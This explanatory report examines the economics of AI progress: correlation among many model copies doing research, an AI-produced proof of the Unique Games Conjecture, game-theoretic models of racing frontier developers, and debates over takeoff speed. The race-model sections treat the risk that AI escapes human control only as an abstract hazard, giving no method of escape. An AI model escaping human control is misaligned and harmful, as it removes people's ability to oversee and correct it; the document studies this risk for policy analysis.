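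The counties that lost their saloons produced 8 to 18% fewer patents a year. Patenting recovered within four to six years, as people found other places to meet. The drop was smaller among women and among ethnic groups that tended to drink in private, and smaller in counties with more churches, barber shops and restaurants. In a later summary for the Cato Institute, Andrews reports no effect in states where voters rejected a ban, or where schools only began teaching the evils of alcohol. Falling alcohol consumption, economic slumps and migration don't explain the result. Disrupted conversation is therefore the most plausible cause, though patents are an imperfect measure of invention.

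Prohibition changed inventors' contacts without changing the number of inventors, so many isolated people would probably find less than the model predicts. Even after patenting recovered, Prohibition left inventors in the affected counties more likely to work with new partners and to patent in new classes of technology.

A large laboratory can provide this kind of contact among its own staff, including specialists who would never have met in a saloon. But it can't easily provide conversation with people from rival companies. Frey worries that noncompete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor, have reduced that exchange in the United States. But people who talk constantly may also end up with the same ideas.

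### Ten thousand copies of one researcher

A frontier developer can run many copies of a model at once and give each a research problem. Whether 10,000 copies can find as much as 10,000 inventors depends on how alike the copies' attempts are. Correlation (ρ) measures this, from 0 if their results are unrelated to 1 if all copies do equally well or badly.

Each copy's result can be split into a shared part, C, and an individual part, U:

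result = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × U

Both parts are draws from a standard normal distribution. A blind spot in the model's training would make C low for every copy on a particular problem. Since C is the same for all of them, running more copies can't improve it, and on average it adds nothing. Only the individual part gives the best copy an advantage over the others, so the expected best is

√(1 − ρ) × E(n)

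*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to derive results like this from the case without correlation. For 10,000 copies with ρ = 0.9, the expected best is 0.316 × 3.85, or about 1.22, which is between the expected best for five independent searchers (1.16) and for six (1.27).

| Correlation among 10,000 searchers | Expected best | Equivalent number of independent searchers |
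|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.44 | about 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | about 190 |
| 0.77 | 1.85 | about 19 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 5 or 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | fewer than 2 |

Adding more copies helps little. A million copies at ρ = 0.9 would reach only 1.54, about as good as ten independent searchers. A company would gain more by making the copies less alike, for example by giving them different instructions, papers to read or experiments to run. Copies that see different experimental results have a reason to search in different directions.

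A small, well-organised laboratory can do slightly better than independent searchers, who sometimes try the same thing without knowing it. If a manager divides up the approaches so that one is more likely to succeed where another fails, ρ becomes negative. For five searchers it can fall to −0.25, which raises the expected best from 1.16 to 1.30. For thousands of searchers the lower limit on ρ is almost zero, so this planning adds very little.

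All these figures assume that the average copy is as good as the average human inventor. If the copies' average result were 2.6 standard deviations better, 10,000 of them at ρ = 0.9 would match 10,000 independent people. Copies also work quickly and can share results immediately. The correlation limits what a company gains by running more copies of one model, but not how good the model can be.

### How alike are the models?

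Research so far has mostly compared the mistakes of different models, which is only indirect evidence about copies of one model doing research. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, even though each model came from a different company. Averaging three forecasts with errors this correlated reduces error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. For human forecasters, Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

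The contrast with humans is probably exaggerated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people independently answered every question with a probability of around 50%, both would miss by about 50 percentage points in the same direction each time, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. The human figure comes from separate research, and its questions may not have been equally unpredictable. The three models are also about two years old.

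*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It finds that this rate is substantially higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. More accurate models may agree more partly because, when they are wrong, they tend to choose answers that are nearly right. But if the trend continues, the most capable models from different companies will make more similar mistakes as they improve.

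A model may also give different answers to the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by taking five answers from each model to each of a set of difficult science questions. It compares every answer from one model with every answer from another and counts the pairs that share the same wrong answer. It then adjusts for how often the remaining models agree on a wrong answer to that question, so that a common mistake doesn't make two models look unusually similar. Repeated sampling could also show how similar the copies of a single model are.

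A few separate companies may add more variety than thousands of extra copies of one model, but less than the number of companies suggests. Suppose five companies run 2,000 copies each, and copies of the same model correlate at 0.9. If the five models were unrelated to one another, the expected best of the 10,000 copies would be about 2.2, equivalent to 44 independent searchers. If all 10,000 were copies of one model, it would be 1.22, equivalent to five or six. If the models of different companies correlated at 0.77, it would be about 1.5, equivalent to ten.

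Human inventors aren't independent either. Many British engineers believed that high-pressure steam was too dangerous. Spiro found that the models' biases across five subject areas closely resembled those of people who made forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five subject areas is a very small sample, but the explanation is plausible, since people also learn from the same books and teachers.

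### A proof by an unfamiliar route

Frey expects language models to repeat the consensus in their training data. In his example, a model trained in 1633 would maintain that the Earth was the centre of the universe. The strongest evidence against his view comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002.

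The conjecture concerns networks of points that each need a colour. Every link between two points has a rule that, once one point has its colour, allows exactly one colour for the other. Suppose a network is guaranteed to be one where some choice of colours satisfies 99% of the rules or one where no choice satisfies even 1%. The conjecture holds that, with enough colours, telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless one exists for a huge family of other problems that experts believe to be intractable. If the conjecture is true, many standard methods for finding approximate solutions to other problems are the best possible.

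Proofs in this area often depend on an error-correcting code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy to survive mistakes. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said that OpenAI's model had invented a "completely new bizarre code". Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her reaction in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found that the code was neither of the ones specialists would have expected, and she still thinks a more natural code might also work. The main proof comes with a version that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify.

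AI had produced unusual mathematical ideas before. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane. The key ideas in the disproof came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

People also found a new route towards the Unique Games Conjecture on their own. Dor Minzer, a professor at MIT, had worked on related questions for seven years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on September 11 friends told him of rumours that OpenAI had a proof. Three days later Minzer and two graduate students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026) says they used a new error-correcting code of their own.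 Their work also showed that if a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, it is still NP-hard to find such a colouring using any larger fixed number of colours. OpenAI's results were stronger, but three people with very little computing power had independently found an important part of the answer.

The same unreleased OpenAI model produced results in dozens of fields. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) sorts those related to theoretical computer science, combinatorics and logic alone into 103 families. This range is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single model can only reproduce what most experts already think. But the results don't show how alike the model's copies are. Every copy that solved the Unique Games problem might have found the same strange code, and all the copies might miss the same alternative approach.

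Mathematics also suits a search by many copies unusually well, because Lean can check a proof automatically. If 9,999 copies fail and one succeeds, the company can pick out the success, and it doesn't matter that the failures were all alike. New training methods for large AI models are harder to judge. A company can try only a few at full scale, and if it uses copies of the same model both to propose methods and to choose which ones to try, the copies that choose are likely to miss the same flaws as the copies that proposed them.

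## Do rival AI developers move faster than a single one would?

The pace of AI depends on how many good ideas developers find and on how hard each developer chooses to look for them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

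These statements suggest that rivalry speeds up development, but they don't show by how much, and companies may find it convenient to blame their competitors for the pace. Economists have tried to estimate the size of the effect with models.

### A race with a shared risk

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows several developers through takeoff, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, which produces stronger models. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Each developer's compute doubles every six months.

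With Gan's baseline numbers, the length of takeoff follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

where T is the length in months and x is the research share in percent. A share of 50% gives 18 months, and a share of 25% gives 22.1. Halving research costs only about four months because the pace grows with the square root of research compute, and because a slower developer reaches each later stage with more compute.

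The danger is that AI escapes human control or fails catastrophically. Half of this danger comes from having capable models in use, and half from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Slower development allows more safety research, but it also means more months of exposure to dangerous models.

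Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business.

Developers benefit from speed because money that arrives sooner is worth more and because an earlier developer is more likely to win a large commercial prize. In the baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

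### When is another month's delay worth it?

If the developers are identical, each slows down until

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols mean:

- V is the "value of a month", the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard.
- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later.
- κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize.
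- π is the prize's share of everything at stake. If the prize is worth Π and each developer's business is worth B whether or not it wins, π = Π/(Π + NB).

The condition comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by arriving a month later. Each developer accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total hazard by V/N. The developer loses r through the delay and κ(N − 1)π/N through its lower chance of winning the prize. Setting V/N equal to the sum of these losses and multiplying by N gives the formula.

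In the baseline there are three developers, r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5%, and the prize is worth three times as much as one developer's business, so π is one half. The right-hand side is then 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5, or about 8.3% a month. The 0.25 reflects ordinary impatience, the 0.50 arises because each developer ignores the two-thirds of the losses that would fall on its rivals, and the 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

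A common rule would set the same research share for every developer to maximise their joint payoff. Somebody wins the prize however fast they all go, so the contest no longer affects the best speed, and the condition becomes V = r, or 0.25% a month. Setting N to 1 gives the same condition, so in this version of the model a single developer would go as slowly as rivals under a common rule.

| Developers | V required for another month's delay | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
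|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first rival makes most of the difference, shortening takeoff by more than 41 months. A third developer shortens it by about ten more months. With four developers, all of them already put everything except the 5% for safety into research, so adding a fifth changes nothing.

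### An example, not a forecast

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them "for the sake of example". Gan assumed that three racing developers would put half their compute into research and then chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore does not predict 18 months for three developers, and the contest's 7.5% is the remainder that impatience and ignored losses do not explain. The model adds the comparison with other numbers of developers.

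The contest matters a lot in that comparison, but its share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends on the order of the calculation. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, three developers would take 55 months and the risk would be 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. But if developers first take full account of the hazard they create, the contest explains only 39% of it. The two forces multiply each other, so neither has a single correct share. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% or 20%, depending on the order.

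A more serious weakness is the assumption that extra developers don't add any hazard of their own. At the same research share, the table gives five developers the same total hazard as one. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount, the condition becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

The contest part now peaks at three developers. A fourth would lower the right-hand side from 8.3% to about 8.0%, so each developer would slow down slightly. A single developer would take 55 months, still far longer than three rivals would. Total risk rises in this version too as the number of developers goes from one to five, because there are more of them to cause a catastrophe.

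The baseline also fails for short takeoffs. If takeoff at a 50% research share lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes rivals settle on that share. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so going faster avoids more exposure. If κ keeps its original value, developers race at the maximum share and shorten a 12-month takeoff to 9.4 months. This is a problem for the baseline because the published forecasts that Gan cites have medians of 9 to 18 months, a range that includes takeoffs this short.

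Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, the model's developers would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5–10%, but these do not assume a fast takeoff. The model leaves out revenue from customers during takeoff, which gives real developers a reason to put less compute into research.

### Slowing down alone

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Gan calculates that if one of three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. A milder cut to 5% by one developer leaves the risk at 65%, compared with 40% if all three made it.

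Starting from equal shares, rivals respond to a small cut by one developer by slowing down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speeding up if it is less. For three developers the threshold is 3, which is the baseline value of Π/B, so a very small cut produces no response. For four developers the threshold is 8, so the other three would want to speed up, but in the baseline they already put as much as they can into research. A small cut is therefore more likely to backfire in a more crowded field only if rivals can still go faster.

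Spending more on safety also reduces risk less than it first appears. If all three developers raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The risk falls to 53.6%, but with the same safety share and a common rule on research it would fall to 4.1%. A safety agreement with no limit on speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would leave developers with the same incentive to raise their research share.

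A common rule that stretched takeoff to 69 months would be hard to sustain, so Gan also calculates the best rule that delays the end of takeoff by no more than a year. That rule allows 7.7% for research and reduces the risk to 47%. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping research at 15% from January 2027 and estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Putting 15% into Gan's formula for the length of takeoff gives a delay of about seven months. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that even a drastic cut in research would cause a delay of a year or less.

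### Publishing everything

If every developer published its capability findings immediately, no one could get ahead, and the prize would no longer reward speed. Each developer's research would also move everyone forward and increase a risk they all shared. In Gan's model, this brings the condition back to V = r without anyone enforcing a limit on research. The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning to propose that developers publish the results of a required amount of safety research. A company that used the compute for capability research instead would supply all the compute and share the benefit with its competitors.

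Publication had the opposite effect in Cornwall, where good results in *Lean's Engine Reporter* won engineers commissions and each could build on the others' work. The model includes no gain from building on others' work, since three developers that share everything advance no faster than one developer with the same research share. Real developers that shared their results would at least avoid repeating one another's failed experiments. Publication could therefore weaken the motive to race while making each unit of research more productive, and the model can't show which effect would be larger.

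Gan also points out that in practice developers would keep some research private, any delay in publishing the rest would give them a head start, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

### Dividing a fixed supply of chips

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about competition with a different argument. They study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The industry has fixed resources, and each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

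When more firms share the same pool of chips, each puts a larger fraction into speed and a smaller fraction into safety. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the pool holds 100 chips. If two firms have 50 chips each, each uses 30 for speed and 20 for safety. If ten firms have 10 each, each uses 8 for speed and 2 for safety. The total for speed rises from 60 chips to 80, and the total for safety falls from 40 to 20.

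In the model, firms also expect to gain from AGI, even after allowing for the risk, only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number they expect to lose, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe just the same, so it may as well try to win. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, finds a similar trap in a separate model, where smaller disasters along the way fail to slow the race because the winner still takes everything.

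Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number, but below that number it can make AGI safer, because each firm has enough resources to pursue both speed and safety. Restricting chips could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

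The two models differ mainly in whether a new developer adds to the industry's total compute. In Gan's model it brings its own, so a fourth developer increases the total by a third. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it draws on a fixed pool of resources, which leaves less for the others. To go faster, firms give up service to customers in Gan's model and safety in the other. The fixed pool is probably closer to the truth while chips are as scarce as they were in 2026. Over several years, demand from more developers may lead manufacturers to build more chip factories, which would favour Gan's assumption.

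More total spending on speed does not necessarily make the leading developer finish sooner. In Gan's model, four times as much research compute doubles the pace. Four equal developers that merged and devoted the same share of their compute to research could therefore advance twice as fast as any one of them alone. A merged developer would have less reason to hurry but would be more able to, and a government project competing with another country might have both the reason and the ability.

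The models also differ on whether one firm's restraint would slow its rivals. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer path, its competitors should slow down too, which may leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, developers respond much more weakly, or not at all. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may sincerely want industry-wide rules because these relieve the pressure on each of them. Critics suspect such rules would mostly protect the profits of established companies, and both could be true.

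### Could rivals slow down together?

Fudenberg and Koh compare two rivals with a single firm. In their model, both firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Only further development creates risk, so the risk depends on how far they go before stopping. A firm continues as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the hazard that step adds.

Suppose another month of development raises profits by 2% when no rival is near and by 3% when a rival is level. The hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. A single firm would stop at month 20, when the hazard reaches 2%. Two firms that could immediately see each other stop would stop no earlier than the single firm and no later than month 30. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, neither may ever stop.

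Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard the firms would face in a race:

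- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing all the way no longer makes sense, even against a rival that always races.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety, but each would still race if it expected the other to. Mutual restraint is possible here because a firm can respond when its rival speeds up. Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole of takeoff, so they can't threaten to respond. Secrecy weakens the threat because, in the middle range, a firm that can hide new models for long enough before releasing them can cheat and build a lead that its rival can't erase.

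This is a real objection to the claim that rivals must race, but it covers only two firms, each with one competitor to track. People who are behind may also react less calmly than they do in the equations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind chose a fast, unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. Players chose it frequently even when the maximum private risk was 90%. An experimental game can't reproduce the stakes of frontier AI, but a field with one leader and four followers has more developers who are behind than a field of two.

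### Why the formulas don't fit thousands of workshops

Gan's two formulas give opposite answers for 10,000 inventors. In the first, V would have to exceed about 2,500% a month before anyone slowed down, because each inventor counts only a ten-thousandth of the losses from a catastrophe. In the second, which fixes the hazard per developer, the threshold is about 0.76%, because each inventor has almost no chance of winning the prize and so has little reason to race. Yet 10,000 separate sources of hazard would still make catastrophe practically certain, however slowly each inventor worked.

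Neither answer describes industrial Britain. If there is no catastrophe to avoid, delay saves nothing and V is zero. Even a single developer in Gan's model would then put as much as possible into research, so adding rivals would make no difference. The number of developers affects speed in this model only because slowing down can protect them all.

British inventors worked with dangerous machines. A boiler explosion could kill people nearby, and fear of explosions may have delayed high-pressure steam. But an explosion at one mine did not put engineers at other mines out of business, and much of the damage fell on the mine where it happened, so mine owners had good reason to be careful however many rivals there were.

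British inventors also did not compete for one large prize. Samuel Grose's better insulation did not make Arthur Woolf's improved valve worthless, and an engineer could earn a good living from commissions without being first. Isaac Johnson started making improved cement after William Aspdin did, and later took over Aspdin's works. Watt's patent came closer to a single prize, but its expiry did not start a race, and steam engineering in Cornwall stagnated for a decade.

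Most improvements were also cheap to attempt. John Kennedy could adjust spinning mules he already owned, and a craftsman who found one trade crowded could take his skills to another. Frontier AI developers have to commit billions of dollars before they know whether they will lead, so there are few of them and coming second is expensive. A Cornish investor with shares in several mines gained whenever any engineer found a way to burn less coal, so he had no reason to want a common rule on how fast engines improved.

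## Do fewer developers mean bigger jumps?

A jump can happen in one developer's product, in the field's best capability, or in what the public sees, and its size can differ a lot among the three. As an example, the table lists the models that set a new record between March 2025 and March 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many tests.

| New record-holder | Developer | Date | Score | Gain on the old record |
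|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 144.63 | n/a |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 |
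| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 |

The field's best score rose by 13.9 points in eight steps, none larger than 2.8. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.4 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so someone who used only Google's record-setting models saw a jump three times the size of the field's largest. The scores are uncertain by about two points either way, so some of the smaller steps may be noise.

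Having several developers can break progress into smaller steps without changing its pace. Suppose five equally advanced developers each improve by 10 points a year and release one model a year, at evenly spaced times. Each new model is 10 points better than its developer's last one, but only 2 points better than the best model already available. A single developer on the same schedule would raise the best available model by 10 points at once. It could release models more often, but it would have no competitors pushing it to do so.

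### Why averages are steadier with many inventors

Concentration can also make the pace itself less steady. Suppose each developer's yearly advance varies independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of σ. The field's total advance then has a standard deviation of

σ√H

Here H is the sum of the squared shares, with each share written as a fraction. It equals the concentration index divided by 10,000. A developer with share s adds s²σ² to the variance of the total. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the total variance is σ²H and the standard deviation is σ√H.

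If σ is 20 percentage points, 10,000 equal inventors give 20 × √0.0001, or 0.2 points, and five equal developers give 20 × √0.2, or about 9 points. On a bell curve, a field with five developers would advance at least 9 points faster than usual about one year in six. With 10,000 inventors, even one extra point would be extraordinary.

The economist Xavier Gabaix applied this reasoning to whole economies in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011). One firm's luck should hardly affect an economy of millions of equal firms, but real firms differ enormously in size. Gabaix estimated that the individual fortunes of the 100 largest American companies explained about a third of the variation in the country's output growth.

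The formula assumes that developers succeed and fail independently, which they don't. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation becomes

σ√(H + ρ(1 − H))

| Correlation | 10,000 equal inventors | Five equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 0.2 | 8.9 points | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 | 14.1 points | 15.5 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |

If inventors' progress has a correlation of only 0.2, the combined progress of 10,000 inventors is as unsteady as that of five independent developers. At 0.5, the number of developers makes little difference. Many things can cause correlation. For example, everyone in Cornwall gained the legal right to use Watt's condenser on the same day in 1800, and AI developers buy each new generation of chips at around the same time.

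Developers also copy one another's ideas. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. But developers may not all adopt an idea at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments the blogger began in 2024, looks at each company separately on Epoch's index and finds that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The field as a whole sped up once, because OpenAI led after its own acceleration and Anthropic then caught up.

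The formula also describes a total, but people who worry about sudden jumps mostly care about the best model. One engineer's success could raise the best duty in Cornwall a lot with little effect on the average. Averaging therefore helps explain how steadily an economy benefits from a technology more than how suddenly its best example improves.

### Hanson's small lumps

Hanson makes the averaging argument in words on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A small, secretive team can transform one of a firm's products. A nation combines the work of many teams, so a single innovation matters much less to it, and nations grow more steadily than firms. He thinks that most innovation, in software as much as in washing machines, comes from detailed practice and only a small part from abstract theory.

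Hanson argues that AI able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would need a range of abilities closer to a nation's than to a single product's. He therefore expects a great many teams to build it, probably in many firms and with a lot of sharing, and no team to be very far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero refuted this. In 2017 this Google DeepMind program learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used none of what people had learned about the game, yet it surpassed earlier programs trained on human play. Yudkowsky stressed how fast it improved without redesigning itself. If one small team could do without human knowledge of Go, another might do the same in a much wider field.

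Hanson replied that one large AI advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one very large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of the usual size of earthquakes. He said two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He also thought Go was too narrow to be strong evidence, since individual products often improve in big steps. Yudkowsky objected that if only a fully general AI could count as evidence, Hanson might not find out that he was wrong until it was too late.

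Hanson answered in another post on Overcoming Bias with a test that people could carry out in advance. Bigger advances generally attract more citations. Dividing each paper's citations by its field's average gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. If machine learning advanced in unusually large lumps, a few of its papers should have an unusually large share of its citations. Hanson predicted that they would not.

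Hanson himself pointed out a weakness in the test. Citations may depend on how a paper ranks within its field rather than on how much it achieved. Suppose the best paper in one field is twice as valuable as a typical one, and the best paper in another is 200 times as valuable. If researchers cite whatever is best, both papers might receive 50 times the average number of citations, and the citation counts wouldn't show the difference. Hanson thought this unlikely, and later suggested looking at the value of patents as well.

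A reader of the blog raised a different problem. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, but none produced any explosive yield until the whole device worked. Small research advances can therefore add up to a large jump in what a technology can do. Another reader described more ordinary progress in Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes contributed about 80 points each, a few contributed 25 to 35, and the rest came from many small ones.

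### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano has a more direct argument that large jumps should be rare. If a company can build something very useful this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version last year. He applies this to AI that improves AI, arguing that mediocre versions will come before great ones and will already speed up research.

Yudkowsky replies that some inventions have no weaker version worth having. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts his point that the Wright brothers didn't enlarge an aeroplane that already flew a little. His favourite example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Similarly, a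 developer might make its models a hundred times larger several times with only modest results, then get enormous results from the next hundredfold increase.

Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both, whereas AI companies do select for usefulness. The essay compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department, then goes from almost no sales to millions overnight when it does. A company that cared about profit wouldn't have missed such an easy gain for so long.

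This argument is stronger when there are many developers. Suppose each has a 30% chance in a given year of noticing a particular neglected gain. A single developer would usually miss it. With five independent developers, there is an 83% chance that at least one would notice it, and with 10,000, at least one almost certainly would. But if all the developers follow the same fashions, they may all neglect the same thing, and a large gain can build up however many developers there are.

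The two men also disagree about what to measure. In an example from the essay, an AI's IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely when it goes from 66 to 200, even though the rate of growth is the same.

Measures of real AI systems have a similar problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A graph of time horizons could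 show a jump where the model's ability had improved only slightly.

Christiano doesn't rule out sudden change, and gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### How much came from the largest innovations?

Researchers can now check part of the dispute by rerunning old training methods and comparing them with new ones. An earlier study estimated that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which innovations were responsible.

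Researchers trained small models, removed one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same score. Most components saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the modern method was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains together.

Two innovations became more valuable as models grew. One was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly with one another. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The new rule, named after a model called Chinchilla, increases both in equal proportion, while the old one, named after Jared Kaplan, favoured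 larger models.

Efficiency gains multiply, so the table uses logarithms to calculate each gain's share of the total. For example, two successive tenfold gains would each contribute half of a hundredfold total.

| Innovation | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better division of compute | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the others examined | 2.6 times | 12% |
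| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

This is far lumpier than one would expect from Hanson's account. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and the missing gains may well have come from many small improvements. Even if all of them did, the two big innovations would still make up about 72% of the larger total, and the transformer alone 59%.

The 352-fold figure, however, is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and a slightly different trend would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are.

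The transformer's advantage also grew as developers built larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at the scale of models in 2017, when Google researchers published the design. Compute budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain was equal to roughly three years of that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version of this pattern, in which a leap in algorithms brings no further gain until developers have enough compute to use it. A shortage of chips would then spread the gains from even a very large discovery over time.

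Google's discovery also didn't put the company far ahead of everyone else, because Google published it and OpenAI could then build ChatGPT on it. The size of a discovery doesn't determine how long one team keeps it to itself. This evidence counts against Hanson's claim that most value comes in small lumps, but it is more consistent with his claim that no team gets far ahead.

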